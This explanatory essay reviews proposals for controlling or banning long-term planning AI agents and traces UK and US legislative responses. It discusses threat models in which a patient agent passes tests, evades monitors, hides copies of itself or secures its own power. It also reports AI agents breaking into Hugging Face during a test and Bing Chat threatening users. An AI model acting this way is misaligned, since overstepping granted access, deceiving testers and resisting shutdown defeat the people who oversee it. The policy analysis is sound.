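Liability doesn't adequately deter the worst outcomes. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid a disaster that would kill everybody than one that would bankrupt it. After a successful takeover, there might be no court to sue in. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation because he doesn't think either is enough alone. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him on this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees.

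The last tool is to limit how much an agent may do by itself. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face rank systems by how much control a person gives up. At the lowest level, a model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the highest, an agent can write and run new code without fixed constraints. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level and that developers should not build systems at the highest level.

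They also propose a ban, but on autonomy rather than long-term planning. It would cover an agent that can run any code for ten minutes, and could permit a planner that has a 30-year goal but needs a person's approval for each step. As with Osogami's limit on the number of actions, the protection depends on whether that person understands what they are approving.

All these measures work even if nobody knows an agent's goals, because they reduce its opportunities to seize control. In the earlier worked example, an agent with a long time left to run obeyed unless it had at least a 0.8 chance of seizing control. Good monitoring could keep the chance below that. But a patient agent would wait for a better chance, and the protection would end if it became better at evading the monitors than they were at catching it.

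### Powerful systems without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building "Scientist AI" instead of agents. This system would explain and predict the world without acting on it. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true.

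The system would keep several theories in play and weigh them by how well the data supports them. For a proposed action, the standard formula is

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one theory of a chemical process is 90% likely to be correct and implies that a new procedure is harmless, while the other is 10% likely and implies a 30% chance of an explosion. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, but a system that used only the more likely theory would report no risk.

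Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to speed up research, since it could identify informative experiments without a reinforcement learner to run them. Developers could use it to study how to build still more capable AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. When an agent proposed an action, the guardrail would estimate the probability of various harms and allow the action only if each probability was below a set limit. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail would block the procedure above.

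The guardrail is the most direct answer to the problem of untestable agents. It predicts the likely effects of each action, even after deployment, and works without establishing whether the agent is trustworthy. But it could miss a harmful plan whose steps look harmless separately. To block the first step, it would have to model a deceptive agent well enough to predict the later ones. Bengio and colleagues intend their system to understand dangerous agents in this way without becoming one.

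#### Would it stay free of goals?

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect that it would. The training objective would not depend on what happens after the system answers, so training would never reward an answer for its effects. Current chatbots trained on people's reactions lack this protection. The objective would also have a single best solution, the correct probabilities. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution, whereas a reward maximiser may use extra power to find better ways to cheat.

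Predictions can still influence events. A forecast that a candidate will win an election may help them win, and a system that learned to favor forecasts that come true would have something like a goal. The paper's remedy is to ask the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything, so that its forecasts can't make themselves true in the world they describe.

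This remedy has a drawback that seems hard to avoid. A doctor who asks whether a patient will recover wants to know about the real world, where the doctor is about to follow the system's advice. The doctor could instead ask what would happen under each treatment, but every such question needs careful wording, and busy users will take shortcuts.

The guarantee applies to the best possible solution, but a real neural network only approximates that solution, and its errors could include goal-directed habits learned from human text. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it offers arguments about this problem rather than measurements of a finished system.

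The easiest way for goals to return is for a person to add them. A program could ask Scientist AI which of a thousand actions would most increase a company's profit over ten years, carry out the best one and ask again. Together, the two would form a long-term planning agent, and Scientist AI's reliable forecasts would make it an unusually good one. Scientist AI can therefore be safe in itself and still make dangerous agents easier to build, so its owners would have to control who could use it and for what.

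The paper is also more cautious about imitation than Cohen was in 2024, although he co-authored it. It warns that a system trained only to imitate people could learn human self-preservation and dishonesty, then outdo people by running many copies that communicate very quickly. Scientist AI is meant to explain what people write, including why somebody might lie, rather than produce more text like it.

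### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise behind most of these proposals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They distinguish a system's intelligence from its power to affect the world. They argue that even if nobody can limit its intelligence, people decide how much power to give it, and can keep control through familiar engineering methods such as audits, fail-safes and restricted access.

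"AI as Normal Technology" argues that no sensible organisation would give an important job to an unproven system. The system would first have to do well in less important jobs, where any tendency to pursue its goal in absurd ways would show. The paper treats deception by AI as an engineering problem to solve during development and use. It opposes restricting AI to a few companies, because the restrictions are hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on companies whose mistakes affect everyone. It recommends that governments instead help society withstand harm and recover from it, for instance by strengthening cyber defences and collecting incident reports.

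OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki make a similar argument in an essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times. They compare AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which made cars safe enough for wide use without stopping people from driving.

Resilience helps no matter which forecast is right. The July attack depended on exposed login credentials, and better security would have closed that route to criminals as well as to AI agents. Hugging Face also recovered. It shut the agents out and found that they had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

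But the same incident weakens the argument about power. OpenAI's agents took power that nobody at Hugging Face had decided to give them, during a test that OpenAI believed it had sealed off. Promoting systems gradually from minor jobs to important ones also assumes that a dangerous system will misbehave early, but a patient agent would do well in every minor job for the same reason it passes tests. Resilience allows people to learn from accidents they survive, but Cohen's argument is about an accident they might not survive.

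### Voluntary restraint

Developers can also slow down without waiting for a law. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei considers six weeks substantial, because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six months to a year. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that it would delay great benefits and let authoritarian states build the technology first, and that developers can build AI safely.

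Amodei also argues that good safety practices spread between companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Westover argues for acting early on the grounds that a company that makes a real sacrifice now is more believable than one that promises to stop when things become dangerous.

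The six-week training delay appears to have very little direct effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median estimate of two to three days, about 5–7% of the delay, but suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

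Anthropic's second measure has a larger effect in the same forecasting model because it slows the research itself. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable. If it did this throughout a period of rapid progress, the forecasting model predicts a delay of about two weeks before AI fully automates AI research and about four weeks before it automates nearly all office work. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

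These are medians of very wide ranges, from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, and they measure only lost time. Anthropic says it wants to do safety work before it trains the model, and six weeks of good work could be very valuable even if rivals don't pause. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the work is that valuable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it decides for itself when the work is finished. The post adds that the company's share prospectus of October 26 had already mentioned a delay of more than a month.

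Competition limits how much any company will restrain itself. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, which was expensive, because of Astra's hacking ability. Outside testers then told the company that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and it released the model anyway. Each week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Voluntary restraint is therefore least dependable for an agent that seems safe and sells well, as a patient agent that has passed its tests would.

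### How much evidence should a rule require?

Many disagreements over these alternatives are about whether governments should act on a danger that nobody has observed. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047. This is a serious argument against a ban, which would cause large losses if the danger turned out not to exist and would be hard to reverse once an agency and its rules were in place. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and consider it meaningless to put a probability on the risk from human-level AI, because there is no past data to check it against.

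Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. A government that waits for proof before requiring such reports may wait indefinitely. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years, and technology companies now employ or fund many of the researchers who produce evidence about AI.

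Casper and colleagues also warn against trusting a clean record. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Nine successes are weak statistical evidence of safety. If each flight had an independent 28% chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would be 0.72⁹, or about 5%. An engineer could therefore have ruled out only risks above about 28% per flight with 95% confidence.

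The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues also called for evaluations, incident reports and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that these proposals gave regulators no particular role. Neither side has a good reason to oppose a law like SB 53, which commits a government to very little and produces evidence. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on such laws, and California's allegation about the undisclosed incidents is what they would predict.

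A ban on long-term planning agents is harder to assess because more research can't supply all the missing evidence. Regulators will learn from disclosure laws how often current agents deceive people or break out of tests, but not whether a much more capable agent would seize control, since the only conclusive observation would be the disaster itself. Requiring direct evidence would therefore in effect rule out a ban in advance, but without any evidence requirement, regulators could justify banning almost anything. A workable standard would have to accept indirect evidence, such as signs that models increasingly try to maximize their score or hide their reasoning, and specify beforehand how much is enough.

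### What a ban could be combined with

Most of these policies could support a ban. The 2024 proposal already requires developers to report to regulators, and laws like SB 53 provide offices and deadlines for reporting. Legislators would mainly need to add to these reports the facts that identify a long-term planning agent: what the developer rewards, over what period, and which earlier models the agent builds on.

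Under permission on proof, developers could seek exemptions from a ban by making their case for one design at a time, and the ban would remain in place for everything else. Identification, monitoring and liability would cover the many agents that fall below a ban's threshold, including groups of weaker agents that become dangerous together. A ban should not shield developers from lawsuits over these permitted agents. Researchers could legally keep making progress with Scientist AI, provided the ban also covered programs that turn its forecasts into plans. Voluntary delays could give legislatures a little more time to debate, and waiting periods could slow AI research until a ban took effect.

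Resilience is only partly compatible with a ban. Better cyber defences make a takeover harder with or without one. But Narayanan, Kapoor and OpenAI's leaders also want many people to have access to powerful AI, while Cohen and colleagues want to control the trained models that somebody could cheaply turn into a planner. Under such controls, a government could let the public use these models through a company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse, but could not let everyone download them.

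## How have legislators and governments responded?

Cohen put the idea of regulating long-term planners to legislators more than a year before the *Science* article. On January 25, 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, he and Michael Osborne were the first witnesses in an inquiry into AI by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI could "kill everyone", but that the danger came from a narrow class of algorithms. He said governments could restrict those algorithms and leave the rest of AI alone.

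### The hearing of January 2023

Stephen Metcalfe, who had started Parliament's all-party group on AI in 2016, asked whether people couldn't "just pull the plug". Cohen agreed that they could with the AI of the day, but said that a system much smarter than people would avoid arousing suspicion while anyone could still switch it off, and might begin by copying its code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and asked instead about using repeatability to check that a system does what its users want. Cohen replied that this could work in some settings, but that a batch of tests would do little to show whether a system would do something catastrophic.

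Aaron Bell compared the worry to fears that the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory, would accidentally end the universe. Cohen answered that both fears seem reasonable at first, but only the one about AI still seems reasonable on closer examination. Physicists had better evidence, however. Cosmic rays with more energy than the accelerator can produce have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has comparable evidence about artificial planners, so examining the fear about AI mostly means checking an argument's assumptions, and reasonable people can disagree about those.

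Katherine Fletcher wondered whether a rule could make AI systems aware that they depend on people for electricity and maintenance. Cohen was less confident that anyone could write such a rule. He added that a sufficiently advanced system would become concerned about power failures anyway if they threatened its goals. By his own argument, that concern would give the system a reason to secure the power supply for itself, the opposite of what Fletcher wanted.

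Osborne told the committee about a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a piece of steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then began pushing children in. Dawn Butler then said she was "very worried and nervous".

MPs gave the proposal itself little scrutiny. Tracey Crouch asked how anyone could regulate a technology that nobody could define, and Cohen replied with his category of long-term planning agents. The MPs then asked about black boxes, models whose inner workings people can't interpret. No MP asked how long a plan must be to count as long-term, and the lack of a threshold is still the largest gap in the definition.

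### What the committee and ministers made of it

In August 2023 the MPs' committee, by then renamed the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*. The MPs listed twelve policy challenges, the last of which was the possibility that AI threatens human life. They quoted Cohen's image of a deadly button on Mars that nobody would race to press, but didn't mention the class of algorithms he wanted to restrict. Alongside his warning they included a Meta executive's complaint that a focus on human-level AI takes the "oxygen out of the room", and a journalist's suggestion that the threat sounds like bad science fiction and may be nothing more.

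Elsewhere in the report, the MPs rejected the picture of AI behind Cohen's warning. They wrote that nobody should view the technology as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Cohen's argument never depended on sentience. The MPs described AI as a tool that humans instruct and whose output they use, which was fair for a chatbot in 2023 but doesn't fit the agents that spent several days in July 2026 choosing their own targets.

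In March 2023, the government proposed relying on existing regulators and described existential risks from AI as "high impact but low probability". The committee instead wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next legislative programme, partly so that the EU and the United States wouldn't set the rules first. The government replied to the committee in November. According to the law firm Bristows' *AI Governance Update*, the government was setting up a central body to monitor AI risks.

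The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report in May 2024, a month after the *Science* article. It accepted that people will never be able to explain how some models work, and recommended testing their outputs instead. Cohen had also doubted that regulators could inspect a model's reasoning, but he wanted the law to govern the algorithm, and had told the committee that testing outputs would be little help against a catastrophe. The committee also concluded that existential risk might not be an immediate concern but that policymakers shouldn't ignore it, and that a global regime might not be realistic or desirable.

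The MPs also worried about reports that the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had trouble getting access to companies' models for testing before release, although the companies had promised it.

When the House of Lords debated its own report on language models, one peer complained that only seven of the 259 paragraphs dealt with existential risk (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*). The peer quoted the astronomer Lord Rees's comparison with fire insurance, that it is worth paying a substantial premium to guard against a potentially devastating event even if it is unlikely. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a low probability settles the matter, but it doesn't establish how much a government should give up to reduce the risk. A ban on the most capable agents would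 give up a lot if the danger turned out not to exist.

Labour had won a general election by the time ministers answered the final report in January 2025. The new government agreed that Britain needed an AI-specific law. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records the government's promise to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Nearly two years later there is still no such law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the expected bill has not appeared under Keir Starmer or his successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham.

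Ministers returned to the earlier approach. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians called for binding rules on the most powerful systems, in a campaign organised by ControlAI, and the technology department answered that AI was already regulated, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. In May 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told the Commons that the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use" (Westminster Brief). Two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of a model that was never meant for customers. Regulation at the point of use would not have applied until the agents were already inside Hugging Face's servers.

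### Britain's kill switch and its superintelligence bill

In May 2026, more than three years after Metcalfe asked about pulling the plug, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment for this and hold regular emergency exercises, but could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including Butler and George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

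The government didn't endorse the amendment and later rejected a kill switch. Mondaq argues that one can work only if countries agree on when and how to use it. That is true of a model running on servers abroad, but a British switch would at least work on British data centres. The harder problem, which Cohen described to Metcalfe, is that an agent may go unnoticed or copy itself elsewhere before the government uses its emergency power.

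In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. The bill, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. This definition avoids the American bill's ambiguity about which humans a system has to outperform. It is also much closer to Cohen's concern, since an agent that can circumvent the authorities can escape control.

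The definition may still cover tools that no one would call superintelligent. In November 2026 attackers forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said they had used AI tools. If that department counts as a relevant authority and the damage counts as a matter of national security, a good enough hacking program might meet the definition even if it did only what its operator asked.

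Sobel's British bill also covers "precursors", meaning the resources and inputs that somebody could use to build a superintelligence. In Sanders and Casar's American bill, the word refers to abilities a system already has, such as deceiving people. The British government would monitor and restrict the resources and inputs. These controls could take effect before a dangerous system exists, much like those Cohen and colleagues proposed. Neither bill's definition of superintelligence mentions how a system is trained or how far ahead it plans.

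*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill, and that the government answered that it was not the right approach. Seventy is about one in twenty members of the two Houses. The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on November 13. Private members' bills rarely become law, and without government support this one is unlikely to get much further.

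### A government that accepts the danger

Support for some kind of AI law is much broader than support for a ban. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The committee found that existing laws focus on the people who use AI rather than those who design it, and that regulators can't test systems before release, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. Ministers have so far resisted a single regulator. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* says they rejected a similar model for cybersecurity when Lord Birt proposed it in the Lords.

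The most demanding official proposal came in November from the Commons committee that now covers business and science. The committee wants a regulator that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or forbid deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company uses its own definition of "unsafe" and judges its own models.

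A power to pause testing, which would have seemed odd in 2023, makes sense after the July 2026 break-in showed that a test can itself be dangerous. The committee also wants the safeguards to apply while developers are building a system, as Cohen and colleagues do. But under the committee's plan, the regulator would decide case by case, with technical advice from the AI Security Institute, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept. An agent that passed its tests would presumably be allowed to go ahead, unless the regulator treated its training method as a risk in itself.

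Burnham now describes the danger in terms similar to Cohen's. On November 30, 2026, he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story, reports that he attributed this view to the AI Security Institute, which believes it but is not certain. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had earlier warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", a warning that a peer quoted in the Lords (Westminster Brief).

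Burnham proposed guardrails that include human control of AI, openness by developers and oversight by independent experts. He also wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and that the AI Security Institute will publish draft technical standards. An agreement a year away is slow given his own warning, and none of the guardrails would ban the development of any AI system.

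### SB 1047 and the charge of speculation

The first big American fight over catastrophic AI risk was about SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September.

The bill focused mainly on the size of the harm, but it also covered AI that commits serious crimes on its own and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Cohen therefore slightly understates its scope in saying that it was hardly about loss of control.

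Opponents called the bill's scenarios speculative. Three weeks before the veto, Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that this was difficult to reconcile with how hard they were fighting the bill. He said that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had generated much of the opposition, and that its companies stood to lose a lot from liability only if their models might actually cause such harm. His argument is only partly right. A company can object to the cost of audits and lawyers while honestly believing that its models are harmless, and Cohen himself noted that a developer might face penalties for an imminent harm that never happened.

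He had more sympathy for academics who feared losing access to open models, which anyone can download and study. Still, he compared them to virologists who value experiments that make viruses more dangerous, seeing the benefits to their own research more clearly than the risks to everyone else. He argued that if releasing a model carries a substantial risk of catastrophe, researchers should study it in the lab.

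In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size rather than by how people use them, and warned that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. This is a weakness of compute thresholds, but it supports a wider law at least as well as it supports having no law. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter disclosure law.

The charge of speculation now looks weaker for cyberattacks. Less than two years after the veto, AI agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, although on a much smaller scale than SB 1047 envisaged. The charge is stronger against Cohen's own scenario of a deliberate and permanent takeover, which still rests on argument and indirect evidence.

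### Congress before and after the break-in

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The bill lists loss of control among the incidents it covers, so it takes that danger more seriously than SB 1047 did. It also depends entirely on testing. Federal testers have no product to sell and would be harder to pressure than a company's own staff, but an agent that recognises tests can behave well during them whoever runs them.

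Two days after OpenAI told the public about the July break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would require companies to be able to suspend their models, cut off users and shut a system down completely. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could start with milder steps such as slowing a model down. A company that defied a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, and one that committed other violations could pay up to $2 million a day.

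The Act would generally apply to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The revenue condition exempts small firms, but it could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has built a very capable agent and not yet sold anything. Cohen and colleagues worry about exactly this case, a long-term planner in private hands.

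The Act's main power probably would not have stopped the attack that prompted it. OpenAI didn't realise that the agents were its own until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out, so nobody could have ordered it to shut them down in time. The requirements for companies to report certain incidents and keep the records that investigators need, including the model's weights, might have done more. A duty to report might have made OpenAI look harder at the warning signs in May and June.

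Supporters present the Act as a safety feature that would help the industry. Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, argued that cars can go fast only because they have brakes, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. His group backs the Act, as do Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Trump administration, by contrast, has argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive.

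Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Sanders said that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products, and he compared the possible result to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a pandemic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking the subject seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Roll Call reports that he had already called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to end what he considered reckless competition.

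None of these bills has become law. The Congress elected on November 3, 2026, meets in January 2027. Any bill the present Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, so sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce theirs. Casar's idea of a shorter bill, aimed only at AI that builds better AI, suggests the next version of the ban may be narrower.

### Racing with China

President Trump opposes both a ban and most of the milder proposals. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of AI. The order binds federal agencies, not Congress, so legislators could still create the charter system that Sanders and Casar want, but Trump could veto it. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". According to WSOC-TV, he also wrote on social media that the only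 guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget.

Trump's argument assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it, which is disputed. If Cohen is right about capable long-term planners, being first to build one is not an advantage. If he is wrong, a country that stops alone gives up a great deal. The argument about China is therefore a good reason to want other countries to join a ban, but it is not good evidence that there is no danger. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, sees a reason for international cooperation, and called on Trump and Xi to agree on basic inspections and safety standards.

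China's public statements on AI risk have been mixed. In September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as quoted in Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). Two months later, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. A single essay doesn't establish government policy, and Beijing may have diplomatic reasons to sound responsible. But the essay undercuts the common American claim that China would never take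 the danger seriously, which matters because Cohen's condition for an agreement was a shared view of the danger.

International efforts have so far produced little more than declarations. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits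 on risk. The United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

### Danger, tests and bans

Cohen and colleagues argue that capable long-term planners could escape human control, that safety tests can't rule this out, and that developers should therefore not build them. A government can accept or reject each of these claims separately.

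| | Could people lose control of AI? | Role of safety tests | Ban on building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee, May 2024 | Not an immediate concern, but not to be ignored | More testing of outputs | No |
| Commons committee, November 2026 | Wants controls on containment | Independent checks of developers' claims | Case by case |
| Burnham, November 2026 | Yes, possibly soon | Independent assessment | No |
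| Sobel's bill | Yes | May be needed to show what a system can do | Yes |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Yes | Required before deployment | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Not the main safeguard | No, but emergency shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | May be needed to show what a system can do | Yes |

The claim of danger has gained the most acceptance. In 2023 an MP could dismiss it as unrealistic, but by late 2026 a British prime minister was repeating a version of it to Parliament. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. The July break-in probably contributed more to this change than Cohen's argument did, and that affects what legislators want. The agents in July were pursuing a score on one test. The break-in gave lawmakers vivid evidence about hacking,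 bad containment and slow reporting, but none about an agent that waits for years.

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy in 2024 that academics had two respectable ways to avoid his argument without finding a fault in it. They could say that they didn't deal in speculation, or that they were more worried about something else and give reasons to worry about that. Both responses appear in the British committee's work, in Metcalfe's wish to talk about "the actual black box" and in the Meta executive's remark about oxygen. Cohen's complaint is logically fair, since a second danger doesn't make the first one smaller, but it is less fair to legislators, who have limited time and must choose which dangers to deal with first.

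Hardly anyone in government accepts the claim that safety tests fail. Officials have seen companies test their own systems and concluded that somebody independent should do it. That would fix biased tests and undisclosed results, but not tests that the agent recognises. Britain's AI Security Institute has come closer to addressing this problem than any legislature. Its research on models that break the rules of their tasks suggests that this behaviour could become harder to detect as models improve, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* Yet the institute's job is to test models, and nearly every proposal would have it, or a body like it, test more of them.

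Bans have committed supporters in both countries, but no government backs them. Their sponsors have also moved away from the version proposed in *Science* and now want to ban superintelligence, which the public can picture and which they define by what a system can do. Cohen and colleagues chose a narrower target that an official could identify from training plans, but it takes several minutes to explain and has no agreed time horizon. None of the frontier AI laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois, whether in force or yet to take effect, uses the category of long-term planning agents. The modest steps that Cohen said might help in the meantime, such as export controls on chips and more openness about companies' safety tests, have made much more progress.
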